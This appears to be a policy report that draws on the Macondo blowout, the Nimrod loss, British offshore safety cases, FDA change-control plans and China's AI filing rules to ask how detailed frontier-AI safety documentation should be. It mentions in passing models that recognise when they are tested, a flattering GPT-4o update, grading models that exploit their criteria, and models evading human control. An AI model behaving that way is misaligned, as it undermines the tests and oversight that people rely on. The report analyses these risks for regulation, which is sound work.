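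A better response plan would have limited the damage from Macondo, but it probably would not have prevented the blowout. The national commission that investigated the disaster blamed decisions about the well's design, its cement and the procedure for closing it. According to the Oil Spill Commission's *Changing Business as Usual*, Halliburton's cement had repeatedly failed the company's laboratory tests. Its managers still let the job go ahead, apparently without first confirming good results. The people involved had the kind of system-specific evidence that a general plan lacks, but they did not act on it.

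The commission also described a survey of the rig's crew a few weeks before the explosion, in which 46 per cent felt that some colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. Some Transocean crews complained that the safety manual was hard to navigate and did not clearly separate what they had to do from how to do it, so adding detail could have made it worse.

Plans can also fail when people have to use them. *Oil Spill Response Exercises Exposed Serious Vulnerabilities*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, describes later unannounced drills. Staff in charge of the response let emergency calls go to voicemail because they thought the unfamiliar number was spam. In a simulated power cut, one operator could not get an underwater vehicle to work the blowout preventer, the equipment that seals the well. Both problems would have been hard to find by reading the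 companies' plans.

### The Nimrod's own safety case

On 2 September 2006, Royal Air Force Nimrod XV230 caught fire on a routine mission over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. In his speech *Leadership & culture, principles & professionalism, simplicity & safety* (2013), Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, said that fuel had leaked onto an exposed hot pipe and ignited, and called it an accident waiting to happen.

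The air force had a safety case for the Nimrod that was meant to find such dangers. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, drew it up with the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser, according to an extract in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*. The work lasted from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*. Most AI system cards don't get that combination of time, money and outside advice.

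*The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that BAE Systems had left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified", according to its summary in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. A hazard could presumably be both, so the two figures should not be added, but a large part of the analysis was unfinished either way. The rest contained many errors, and the review called the missed chance to prevent the accident tragic.

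Most of the people involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. A safety case written on that assumption could only confirm it, and writing the document became what the review called a paperwork and "tickbox" exercise. Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* quotes a description of the safety case as "virtually worthless as a safety tool". According to the same article, earlier incidents should have served as a warning.

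Cost cutting and staffing problems also contributed. A chapter of *The Nimrod Review* says the ministry had shifted its attention from safety towards business targets, including a 20 per cent cut in costs over five years. In 1998 an internal team had already reported low staffing and declining experience among the people who kept the Nimrod airworthy. A stricter rule about the contents of a safety case would not have fixed the staff shortage.

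The review found the same faults in a significant proportion of the ministry's safety cases, and Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* lists several of them. The documents were too long, used obscure language and were not focused on the major hazards. Effort went into interpreting old data about old equipment, and outside consultants routinely produced the documents. A regulator who simply demanded more detail would probably make safety cases longer, more obscure and less focused on the major hazards.

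Haddon-Cave (2017) still recommended safety cases eight years later. In a speech to the nuclear industry, he compared building one to maintaining a motorcycle, which can be tedious or rewarding depending on the attitude of the person doing it. A good attitude is hard to require by regulation, but a regulator can at least refuse a safety case in which 40 per cent of the hazards are still open.

### Safety cases for British oil platforms

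British offshore regulation gives the regulator that power. In July 1988 a blown gas line caused explosions on Piper Alpha, a North Sea platform operated by Occidental Petroleum. The explosions killed 165 crew members and two rescuers. A public inquiry under Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, recommended in 1990 that the operator of every offshore installation be required to produce a safety case, and regulations made this compulsory from 1993.

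The operator must identify the hazards that could cause a major accident on that installation and show that it has reduced the risks as far as is reasonably practicable. In British safety law, this means it must take further precautions unless their cost would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit. The installation cannot operate until the regulator has accepted the safety case. Before making a material change, the operator must revise the case and get it accepted again. It must also review the whole case thoroughly at least every five years.

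This is much stronger oversight than AI developers face in the EU or California, where they can release a model before a regulator accepts their documents. The British rules let the operator choose its own measures, rather than setting a fixed list of equipment for every platform, but the operator has to defend its choices. Anthropic wants to do roughly the same with its arguments about future models.

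The evidence that the safety case system works is encouraging but fairly weak. Britain has not had another platform disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha. But such disasters are rare anywhere, and Britain reformed other parts of offshore safety at about the same time, including which government body was in charge of it, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the safety cases.

A near miss in 2003 shows that serious failures remained possible. A gas line ruptured on BP's Forties Alpha platform and flooded it with methane. The day was windy and the gas did not ignite, so the Piper Alpha disaster was not repeated. BP admitted breaking the law by letting pipes corrode and paid a $290,000 fine. An engineer who was on the platform told the Oil Spill Commission that BP was preparing to sell the field and was running it at minimum cost. The platform was subject to the safety case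 rules, but a safety case does not prevent corrosion unless the operator maintains the pipes.

### How similar is an AI model to a well or an aircraft?

The Nimrod safety case took nearly four years, partly because BAE Systems had to reconstruct old information about an aircraft that had been in service for decades. OpenAI went from GPT-5 to GPT-6.2 in 15 months, between August 2025 and November 2026, so an AI developer that took four years would finish its safety case long after it had withdrawn the model. But an AI developer can write the safety case while it builds the model, when the test results and the people who ran the tests are still available.

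Macondo is a closer match to AI deployment than a permanent structure would be. Drilling began in October 2009, stopped in November after a hurricane damaged the rig, and resumed in February 2010 with a different rig, the Deepwater Horizon. By April, BP was temporarily closing the well. MMS approved four drilling permits in eleven months while relying on environmental studies from 2007. It faced a difficulty much like that of a company that releases a new model version every few weeks but keeps referring to an old system card. Each change may be small, but someone has to notice when the original assessment no longer fits.

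Engineers understood the hazards of wells and aircraft far better than anyone understands those of advanced AI. MMS could cite an average of seven blowouts for every 1,000 wells started, but no comparable statistics exist for models that evade human control, which makes it harder to estimate the risk numerically in an AI safety case. Even so, past experience was misleading in both disasters. MMS used the record of American spills since 1964 to help predict that oil from deepwater spills would do little damage, and the Nimrod team relied on 30 years of flying. An AI developer whose last four models caused no catastrophe has a much shorter record and should put even less weight on it.

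AI models are also far more general than aircraft or oil wells. A Nimrod had a limited set of missions and a well has one purpose, whereas customers use the same model to write software, plan experiments and run businesses, often with tools the developer has never tested. Nobody could list every way Fjord 3 might cause harm. This objection is weaker for safety frameworks than for AI regulation as a whole, because the frameworks cover only a few kinds of severe harm. Norrland doesn't need a complete list of hazards to explain what prevents its model from helping someone make a biological weapon.

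The case for up-to-date, specific evidence is in one respect stronger in AI than in oil drilling or aviation. Attackers keep looking for ways past a filter, so a filter that worked in March may fail in June even if Norrland has changed nothing. Some models, unlike mechanical parts, can also recognise when they are being tested. A safety case for an AI model can therefore go out of date faster than one for an aircraft.

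Specific evidence is also easier to get for an AI model than for an oil well. An oil company can't cause a blowout to test its response plan, but Norrland can send Fjord 3 thousands of dangerous requests in an afternoon. If the results are bad, it can switch the model off, as OpenAI did with its flattering version of GPT-4o. If the weights have been published or stolen, the situation is more like an oil spill, because Norrland can't switch off copies that other people hold.

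These differences are a better argument for testing each system often than for writing a long document about it. The failures at Macondo and on the Nimrod would both have been easier to spot with a few pages that gave the worst case, the measures against it, the evidence that those measures worked, and the open questions.

### What researchers on AI safety cases have borrowed

Safety cases predate both disasters. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced them in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper that calls for rethinking the foundations of safety cases for frontier AI. They have since spread to healthcare, high-rise buildings and cars that use machine learning. The paper notes that a growing number of researchers want to apply these industries' methods to advanced AI. It adds that frontier systems "in some deployment contexts" meet the basic definition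 of a safety-critical system, which is one whose failure could kill people or cause significant damage to property.

The words about context affect how detailed a safety case must be. Fjord 3 might not count as safety-critical as a chat assistant, but it almost certainly would if it could order DNA. A safety case for Fjord 3 in general would have to cover the most dangerous use or list the uses it excludes.

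Researchers have mainly borrowed the structured argument from older industries, where engineers often draw it as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation. The diagram breaks a broad claim into narrower ones and links each to its evidence. Anthropic's eight numbered claims about misalignment did something similar in prose. Such a layout might have helped the Nimrod project, because a claim that a hazard is under control looks weak when the layout shows no evidence for it.

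Safety cases for frontier AI can also use an argument that is seldom available to older industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) cites a template for an "inability argument" about cyberattacks, in which the developer argues that its model cannot do serious harm. An aircraft manufacturer can't argue that fuel is unable to burn, so it has to show that the fuel will not reach anything hot. The inability argument is attractive because it makes most safeguards unnecessary, but it no longer holds once a model is capable of serious harm. The developer then needs evidence about its safeguards, which is closer to what BAE Systems was supposed to provide for the Nimrod.

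Researchers who favour AI safety cases know about the method's failures. The 2024 paper's references include the Nimrod Review and an article on whether safety cases face "an impending crisis". Developers have mostly not accepted the older industries' standard of proof, which OpenAI doubts it can yet match. That doubt is reasonable given the state of the science, but it means a completed AI safety case should give readers less confidence than a good one for a reactor would.

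The hardest practice to transfer may be keeping the document up to date. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* describes the safety case as a "through-life" document, which engineers start when development begins and maintain until they retire the system. It can be long, because it may analyse individual components as well as the whole system. To turn a launch-day system card into a through-life safety case, a developer would have to keep revising it for new tools, jailbreaks and groups of users for as long as any customer could use the model. If every revision needed a regulator's acceptance, as material changes to a British platform do, a company that updates its models every few weeks would spend much of its time waiting, unless the regulator could approve some changes in advance.

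## Medical device software: approving planned changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves some changes in advance for medical devices that use machine learning. A manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan, which describes the updates it plans to make and how it will test them. If FDA approves the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those updates without applying again.

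### Why updates were slow

The FDA authorises a particular version of a device. Most AI devices go through the 510(k) process, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, known as the predicate. According to *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, 96 per cent of the 1,614 authorisations of AI devices between 1995 and June 2026 took this route. The manufacturer generally has to apply again if it later makes a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness.

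That is manageable for a device whose design changes every few years. Machine-learning software can improve whenever the manufacturer gets new data, but approving an AI device sometimes takes more than a year (Carvalho, 2025). Manufacturers generally lock their software after authorisation, according to *AEGIS*, a paper on monitoring medical AI.

*Regulating AI Adaptation* (2024), a study of how often manufacturers update AI devices, points out that locked software, which never changes, can also harm patients. Hospitals buy new scanners and treat different patients, so a model trained on old data may become less accurate. FDA may not notice, because a gradual loss of accuracy isn't a reportable event and so never reaches its adverse event database.

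FDA suggested predetermined change control plans in a 2019 discussion paper, and Congress wrote them into law in December 2022. FDA was already authorising them in 2023, more than a year before it finished its guidance. The law firm Covington (2026) describes this as policy emerging by precedent. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) contains the detailed recommendations. The latest version (FDA, August 2025) describes the same three-part plan. FDA has also drafted guidance on such plans for medical devices in general.

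### What the law allows

Under *§ 360e–4* of the U.S. Code, a plan describes changes that would otherwise need a new application. The device must be safe and effective even if the manufacturer never makes those changes, so a company can't get a weak product approved by promising to improve it later. A device cleared through the 510(k) process must also remain substantially equivalent to its predicate. FDA can set performance requirements for the changes and require the manufacturer to give notice if the updated device doesn't work as intended.

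The law also prevents a series of unreviewed updates from becoming the baseline for the next product. A manufacturer that uses the device as a predicate for a new one must compare the new device with the version FDA reviewed, not with versions made later under the plan. An updated version can serve as a predicate only after FDA has cleared it in a later application. The EU Code addresses a similar problem by requiring that most reference models have had a full assessment themselves.

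### The three parts of a plan

The first part is the description of modifications, which lists each planned change and the reason for it. FDA wants a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. The manufacturer might retrain the software on new data from the same kinds of patients, make it work with additional scanners, or improve it for a group of patients on whom it had too little data. The description should also state how often the manufacturer expects to release updates, whether they will install automatically, and whether every hospital will get the same version.

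The second part, the modification protocol, explains how the manufacturer will make and test each change. It covers data collection, retraining, performance evaluation, and the release of the update to users. The manufacturer sets the pass marks in advance and keeps the test data out of training. The test data should generally come from different hospitals or clinics than the training data. The manufacturer then compares the updated device with both the original and the most recent version. If the update fails, the manufacturer records the failure and doesn't release the update. It may repeat the test if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan.

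In the impact assessment, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change individually. It also explains how one change might affect another and describes their combined effect, since changes that look harmless separately might cause harm together.

This kind of plan falls between a general framework and a report on each model. It applies to one device and sets exact pass marks, but it stays valid through many versions of that device. It is also much harder to change than an AI developer's framework, because a manufacturer generally needs a new application to amend its plan. FDA recommends including a marked-up copy of the plan where practicable.

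### A worked example: checking feeding tubes

One of FDA's hypothetical examples is software that examines chest X-rays of hospital patients. If a feeding tube may be in the wrong place, the software moves the image up the radiologist's queue. FDA uses letters in place of most figures, so suppose the original version detects 85 per cent of misplaced tubes (its sensitivity) and does not flag 90 per cent of the others (its specificity).

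The plan lets the manufacturer retrain the software on new X-rays. Before releasing each update, the manufacturer must test it on 2,000 X-rays not used in its training, 400 of which show a misplaced tube. Its sensitivity must be above 85 per cent and its specificity at least 87 per cent, so the manufacturer can accept a drop in specificity of up to three percentage points to detect more misplaced tubes. To guard against lucky results, the lower end of each measure's 95 per cent confidence interval (the range of true values reasonably consistent with the result) must also meet its limit.

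The first update detects 368 of the 400 misplaced tubes, or 92 per cent, and passes 1,432 of the other 1,600 images, or 89.5 per cent. The lower ends of the two intervals are about 89 and 88 per cent, so the manufacturer can release the update without a review. It changes the labelling to show the new performance, tells users, and keeps a record.

The second update detects 376 misplaced tubes, eight more than the first, but it passes only 1,408 of the other images. That is 88 per cent, with an interval that starts at about 86 per cent, so the update fails. Some hospitals might accept 24 more false alarms to detect eight more misplaced tubes, and the second update may well be the better product. The manufacturer still can't release it under the plan, because it agreed to the limit before it knew the results. It can ask FDA to review the update separately.

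The limit stays at 87 per cent however many updates the manufacturer makes. If the limit were instead three points below the previous version's specificity, four updates could reduce specificity from 90 to 78 per cent.

The advance approval would cover some other changes to the tool but not all of them. Some of these examples are adapted from FDA's scenarios for different devices.

| Change | New application? | Reason |
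|---|---|---|
| Retraining that meets both limits | No | The plan includes it and the update passed |
| Support for more X-ray machines, with equivalent results | No, if the plan includes it | The manufacturer followed the protocol |
| Retraining tested against a different standard for the correct answer | Yes | The manufacturer did not follow the protocol |
| Detecting collapsed lungs on the same X-rays | Yes | The plan does not include this function |
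| Use on patients outside the approved group | Yes | The plan does not include these patients |
| A version that gives results directly to patients | Yes | It creates risks that the plan does not address |

In FDA's scenario, the manufacturer still needs a review even though the software detects collapsed lungs as accurately as it checks feeding tubes. A plan can't change a device's intended use, and FDA thinks it should rarely change the conditions or patients the device is for. Changes too minor to need an application don't belong in a plan, and the manufacturer just documents them. If the manufacturer releases a significant change outside the plan without a review, FDA can seek an injunction or have the devices seized.

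The makers of Fibresolve, which helps diagnose a disease that scars the lungs, have updated it under a plan of this kind. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the new version had to meet the original targets for sensitivity and specificity. It also had to perform about as well as the previous version, or better, in subgroups of patients.

### Why few devices have a plan

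Most manufacturers have not used this option. Patryk Dabek of Washington University in St. Louis and colleagues found that of 794 AI devices FDA authorised between 2023 and 2025, 43 (5.4 per cent) had a plan, as Eglovitch (2026) reported in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives a higher figure for 2024, when 28 of 168 devices (16.7 per cent) had plans. The studies used different samples and may have counted plans differently.

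Dabek and colleagues called this a possible missed opportunity and concluded that unidentified barriers exist. FDA's own procedure may be one. If a manufacturer can't fix the problems FDA finds in a plan, FDA may authorise the device once the manufacturer withdraws the plan. A company that wants to start selling may prefer to drop the plan and deal with updates later. It is unlikely that manufacturers forgo these plans because they have an easier way to avoid review. According to *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, FDA recently denied a petition to exempt computer-aided detection software from 510(k) review and reaffirmed that it prefers these plans.

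The 43 plans also varied in detail. About 90 per cent listed the planned changes, 83 per cent included a protocol, 74 per cent explained how the manufacturer would notify users, and 72 per cent had an impact assessment, so more than a quarter lacked at least one of these elements. FDA's reviewers may have seen more, because Dabek and colleagues worked from FDA's databases and manufacturers can keep trade secrets out of public documents. The figures don't measure the quality of each element, so a plan that allowed a large loss of accuracy would score the same as a strict one. They also don't measure whether devices with plans are safer for patients.

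A more basic objection is that manufacturers can plan only for changes they can foresee. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* argues that foreseeing changes is often impossible for innovative AI, and that an EU proposal to add similar plans to European medical device law would only partly address the problem. The EU's AI Act already exempts providers of high-risk AI systems from a new assessment for changes they defined in advance at the first one. But *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the definition must be. A provider might therefore try to cover almost any change with a vague description, which FDA's emphasis on specific, testable changes is meant to prevent.

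### Generative AI in medicine

FDA developed its approach mainly for software that performs a narrow task. Radiology accounts for about three-quarters of the AI devices it has authorised, and MedTech Dive reported in September that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. In August 2026 FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, seeking comments on how to regulate such devices. The paper does not change FDA's policy, and Covington expects formal policy could take months or years.

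The paper is closely related to the problem of general-purpose models, because companies may build medical products on them. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), FDA noted that these products accept open-ended inputs, give variable answers, and can change when someone edits a prompt or a guardrail. They can also change when the supplier of the underlying model updates it. If a hospital software company built an assistant on Norrland's Fjord 3, an update to the model could alter the assistant's medical advice without any decision by the software company. FDA asked how manufacturers should detect and evaluate such changes.

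FDA is considering several ways to handle updates. The least strict would only require the manufacturer to document a change in its own records, and the strictest would require FDA's authorisation first. Predetermined plans are one option between the two. FDA also asked about a voluntary "master file" for each underlying model. Norrland could give FDA confidential information about Fjord 3 once, and every manufacturer that used the model could refer to it. This would avoid much repetition, but the file would need updating whenever Fjord 3 changed, or manufacturers would be relying on an assessment of an old model.

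For the first approval, FDA suggested testing these products somewhat as medical schools and licensing bodies test doctors, with benchmarks followed by checks in realistic clinical conditions. It also asked whether it should accept more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, doubts that FDA will make this trade, because in her experience it has been reluctant to do so for other devices. She also criticises FDA for not discussing how to specify what a product is supposed to do when its answers vary and it may change continuously. Manufacturers need that specification first, because they derive their pass marks from it.

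Even with a good specification, a company has to grade thousands of free-text answers, and it can use another language model as the judge. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) points out that FDA's guidance on change plans sets no accuracy standard for such a judge. The paper cites evidence that judges from different model families share errors and that models trained on medical grading criteria learn to exploit those criteria, though much of this evidence comes from preprints. It proposes that a manufacturer that uses a judge to choose an update under an approved plan should document an independent clinical evaluation of that update. This would make the plan slower and more expensive to use, but an update that only scored well with the judge would be less likely to reach patients.

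### Applying the idea to frontier models

FDA's plans work because the manufacturer has stated what the device is for and can measure how well it performs. Fjord 3 has no single purpose, and no single figure shows whether a retrained version is safer than the last. A plan that limited only losses in accuracy could have allowed the GPT-4o update that caused the model to flatter its users. To catch the problem, someone would have had to think of testing for flattery beforehand.

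A frontier developer's safeguards have narrower tasks than its models, so they may suit this kind of plan better. Norrland's filter has to block help with biological weapons, and Norrland can measure how often it does. A plan could let Norrland retrain the filter whenever it liked, as long as the lower end of the confidence interval for the blocking rate stayed above 95 per cent. The filter that blocked 96 per cent of 2,000 test requests would just pass, because its interval starts at about 95.1 per cent. One that blocked 95.5 per cent would fail, and Norrland would have to keep the old filter or publish a new report. Because a filter that blocked every request would also pass this test, the plan would need to limit how many legitimate biology questions the filter could block.

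Norrland's test would need more upkeep than the one for feeding tubes, because Norrland would have to add new attacks regularly. Norrland would then need to run the old and new filters on the same requests, because a lower score on a harder test doesn't show that the filter has become worse.

Planning for changes to Fjord 3 itself would be much harder. In another of FDA's scenarios, a manufacturer retrains software that detects when a patient's condition becomes unstable, and finds that the new version can also predict instability. The manufacturer needs a new review to add prediction to the device's approved uses. An unexpected ability in a general-purpose model can matter even if the developer doesn't advertise it. If further training made Fjord 3 better at designing pathogens, customers could use that ability straight away.

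A plan for the model would therefore need upper limits on dangerous abilities as well as minimum standards for safeguards. For example, Norrland could release an update without a new report only if the update scored no higher than the original on specified tests of biological skill and had no new tools. The EU Code's rule for "similarly safe or safer" models is already quite close to this, though the regulator doesn't approve the tests beforehand. Like that rule, the plan would mainly save work on smaller updates.

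California and the EU don't require a developer to get approval before it releases a frontier model, so a plan there wouldn't replace a review. A developer could still put a plan in its safety framework. Norrland could, for example, count a model as "substantially modified" under SB 53 after any change that falls outside the plan or fails its tests. Norrland would then be legally bound to keep to its own limits, and would have a clear rule for when to write a new report. But it could choose very loose limits, whereas FDA can refuse to authorise a plan until the manufacturer tightens its limits.

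## National plans: China's filing rules, the US action plan and British climate law

The FDA reviews medical devices one at a time, and China does something similar for chatbots and other generative AI services. China also has a national framework for AI safety, and the United States has a national action plan. Both documents are general, so the question of how much detail is required applies to them as well as to company frameworks. The most developed legal answer comes from two English court rulings on how much ministers had to know and publish about the individual policies in Britain's climate plans.

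### What the American plan specifies

The White House released its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. According to the White House's *White House Unveils America's AI Action Plan* (2025), it contains over 90 federal actions, to be taken "in the coming weeks and months". McDermott Will & Schulte's *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"* (2025) describes them as nonbinding policy goals. Most promote the industry, for example through faster permits for data centres, but some deal with severe risks. The table shows several of these and one related action on testing, from the full text in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). CAISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department.

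| Action | Lead agency | Timing | Systems covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test for national security risks, in partnership with developers | CAISI | None | Frontier AI systems |
| Look for backdoors and other malicious behaviour | CAISI | None | Adversaries' AI systems used in the American economy |
| Develop better ways to understand and control AI | The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA | None | AI in general |
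| Hold meetings on how to build AI tests | CAISI | At least twice a year | AI in general |
| Make federally funded laboratories use DNA suppliers that screen orders and customers | None | None | None |

The plan names a lead agency for most of its actions, so Congress or a journalist can find out whom to ask. It is harder to show that an agency is late, because only the twice-yearly meetings have a stated date or frequency. The plan is also much less specific about frontier models than company frameworks are. It treats them as a class, and CAISI can choose which ones to test. It sets no threshold for a dangerous result and no consequence for a model that produces one.

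The DNA screening rule is one of the plan's most concrete safety measures, though it isn't about AI models. Suppose a university laboratory uses Fjord 3 to order DNA, and Norrland's filter fails to stop a dangerous request. A supplier that screens its orders might still catch the order, even if Norrland never updated its report after adding the ordering tool. The rule would not cover customers without federal research funding, and the plan doesn't specify which agency should enforce it. But it shows that a government can reduce the risk from every model at once by securing what an attacker would need after getting a model's help.

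According to *How the White House's Action Plan Aims to Build AI Leadership*, the president's first directives under the plan told the government to buy only "ideologically neutral" models, speed up data-centre permits and promote AI exports. The neutrality rule is the closest of these to a check on individual models, since agencies would presumably have to apply it to each model they buy, but it concerns political bias, not severe harm. The plan also told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when deciding on funding, and the president's executive order of December 2025 told the Commerce Department to make states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband money.

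### China's framework

China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 came out on 15 September 2025, a year after the first version. TC260, a technical committee that sets cybersecurity standards, produced it. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, keeps its influence over AI safety through the committee's annual updates to the framework.

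The framework grades risks by level and provides for updating the countermeasures as risks change, according to Science and Technology Daily's *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (2025). SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* explains that it also gives technical recommendations for each stage of an AI system's life. A developer could apply measures sorted by risk level and life stage to any new model without waiting for the committee to revise the text. This is sensible because new models arrive every few weeks, and the document changes only once a year.

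Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, describe the framework as a roadmap for standards. They found that it reflects growing concern about the misuse of open-source models and loss of control over AI, alongside the Communist Party's long-standing concern with the content of information. The detail is therefore meant to come later, in standards that companies can test against. The authorities had issued the main standard for filing generative AI services five months earlier, and it focuses on content.

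### How a company files a service

In China, a company must file a generative AI service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, and it applies through the local office of the Cyberspace Administration. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, explain that such products need two filings, one for the algorithm with the central regulator and one for the service with the provincial regulator.

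Applications that call an already filed model through an API need only a simpler local registration. They should then display the model's name and filing number, or their own registration number. If Norrland filed Fjord 3 in China, a travel company could build a chatbot on it and rely largely on Norrland's filing. Reusing the assessment saves a great deal of work, but the travel company's instructions and tools could make Fjord 3 behave differently from the service Norrland tested.

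Fine-tuned models often have filings of their own. Beijing Daily's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity and Industrial Application Scale* counted 201 filed models in the city, 109 of them fine-tuned versions of models already on file. California's law might not require a developer to report on such a version unless the developer judged the modification substantial.

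### Question banks and pass marks

The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) sets out what a provider should be able to show. It took effect on 1 November 2025, and its stated uses include filing, registration and testing. An assessor who follows it will ask for:

- records of where the training data came from and how much illegal or "unhealthy" material each source contained
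- the rules for the people who label training data, and proof of their training
- security audits of the software, and checks for hidden backdoors in the model
- the results of tests on the model's answers
- a record of the safety assessment after each important update

The provider must exclude any data source in which more than 5 per cent of the sampled material is illegal or unhealthy. Assessors then check at least 4,000 items of the filtered data by hand, and 96 per cent of those items must be acceptable.

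To test the model, the provider builds a list of at least 10,000 keywords, which it updates weekly, and three question banks, which it updates monthly.

| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample for the test | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions covering 31 types of risk | 2,000 | 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90 per cent of answers contain none of the risks |
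| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95 per cent |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | Refuses no more than 5 per cent |

These rules are more precise than anything in SB 53 or the EU Code. The monthly updates make it harder for a provider to train its model on a fixed set of questions. The third bank must include questions about China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so a provider can't pass with a model that refuses every question on a sensitive subject.

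However, the pass marks apply to each whole test, not to each type of risk. A bank of 2,000 questions needs only 50 on any one of the main political and discrimination risks. A model that failed all 50 and answered everything else acceptably would score 97.5 per cent on the full bank, well above the pass mark. The refusal test has the same weakness. It needs only 20 questions out of 500 on each of those risks, so a model that answered all 20 when it should have refused could still refuse 96 per cent of the full set. A separate pass mark for each type of risk would fix this without any extra questions, though the smallest groups of questions might be too small to give a reliable result.

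### What the tests leave out

Eight of the 31 risks are violations of "socialist core values", such as inciting subversion, separatism or ethnic hatred, promoting terrorism or pornography, and spreading harmful falsehoods. Nine are kinds of discrimination. Twelve concern commercial violations and the rights of other people, including copyright, trade secrets, privacy and reputation. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medicine and finance.

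An assessor could place instructions for a biological weapon under terrorism, national security or danger to health. But none of the tests measures the dangers that company frameworks focus on, which are how much a model could help someone make such a weapon, whether it could carry out a cyberattack, and whether it would evade human control. A pass mark of 90 per cent would also be far too low for these dangers, though it may be tolerable for occasional insults about a region of China. If a model gave useful help with one weapons request in ten, an attacker could get that help by asking repeatedly.

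China therefore has a general framework that covers loss of control, and a detailed review of each service that mostly checks for other things. A company can go through the review without its own framework. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud both helped draft the standard, and the Future of Life Institute found no published safety framework from either company.

### Over a thousand filings

Cui (2025) reported that companies had registered 64 generative AI services in China by December 2023 and 302 a year later. The total reached 748 by the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). By 31 October 2026 it was 1,245, and another 955 applications had only a local registration, according to *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告* (2026), a notice the Cyberspace Administration of China published on 20 November. Companies therefore completed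 about 50 filings a month in the first ten months of 2026. By comparison, the US Food and Drug Administration has authorised about 1,600 AI devices in three decades.

These numbers are good evidence that a government can review AI services one by one. The EU's AI Office has a much smaller caseload, with perhaps 5 to 15 companies to supervise when the Code was drafted. But China can handle this volume partly because the tests are standardised and providers can run many of them themselves. Finding out whether a model can help with a pathogen can take an expert weeks, so that kind of testing can't be done at the same speed. The notice also gives only the number of services approved, not how long each approval took.

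China's record on updates is less convincing. The standard requires providers to have a system for repeating their safety assessments after "important" updates, but it doesn't define "important", just as California doesn't define "substantially modified". In September and October 2026, companies completed 133 new filings, while the regulator recorded a change to the details of only one existing filing. Some new versions may have come in as new filings, and minor changes may not need recording. Still, with more than a thousand services on file, one change in two months suggests that the regulator mainly checks services when they enter the market and leaves later versions largely to the companies. The standard's translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology doubt that its stricter measures are enforceable, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and release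 updates rapidly.

### The ruling on Britain's first net zero plan

Britain's Climate Change Act 2008 requires the government to cut net greenhouse gas emissions to zero by 2050 and to keep within five-year limits, called carbon budgets, along the way. Under section 13, the responsible minister must prepare policies that will enable the country to meet these budgets. Section 14 requires a report to Parliament setting out those policies.

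The government published its Net Zero Strategy in October 2021. Three campaign groups, Friends of the Earth, ClientEarth and the Good Law Project, challenged it in court, arguing that the minister had approved it without information the Act required him to consider and had then told Parliament too little. They didn't ask the judge to decide whether the policies were good, which is not a court's job in such a case.

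The argument centred on the sixth carbon budget, which covers 2033 to 2037. Officials had estimated that the policies they could quantify would deliver 95 per cent of the necessary cuts if the government carried them all out in full. They expected other policies to make up the rest. They gave the minister the overall results, figures for each sector of the economy and a list of the quantified policies. They had also calculated what individual policies would contribute, but left those numbers out of the briefing.

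In *Friends of the Earth v Secretary of State for Business* (2022), Mr Justice Holgate of the High Court ruled that this was unlawful. The minister had to consider the risk that policies would fail, and he couldn't judge that risk without knowing how much depended on each one. Suppose a country has to cut 100 units of emissions, and its officials expect 50 from heat pumps, 30 from electric cars and 15 from new forests, for a total of 95. If the heat pump programme has no funding and delivers only half of its expected cut, the total falls to 70. If the forests deliver half of theirs, the total is still 87.5. A minister who sees only the figure of 95 can't tell these situations apart or ask whether the plan relies too heavily on heat pumps.

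The judge also objected that officials had not told the minister which unquantified policies would make up the missing 5 per cent, which of the quantified ones might deliver more, or whether anyone had done further calculations. The Act allowed them to rely on judgement alone, but the minister needed to know if they had.

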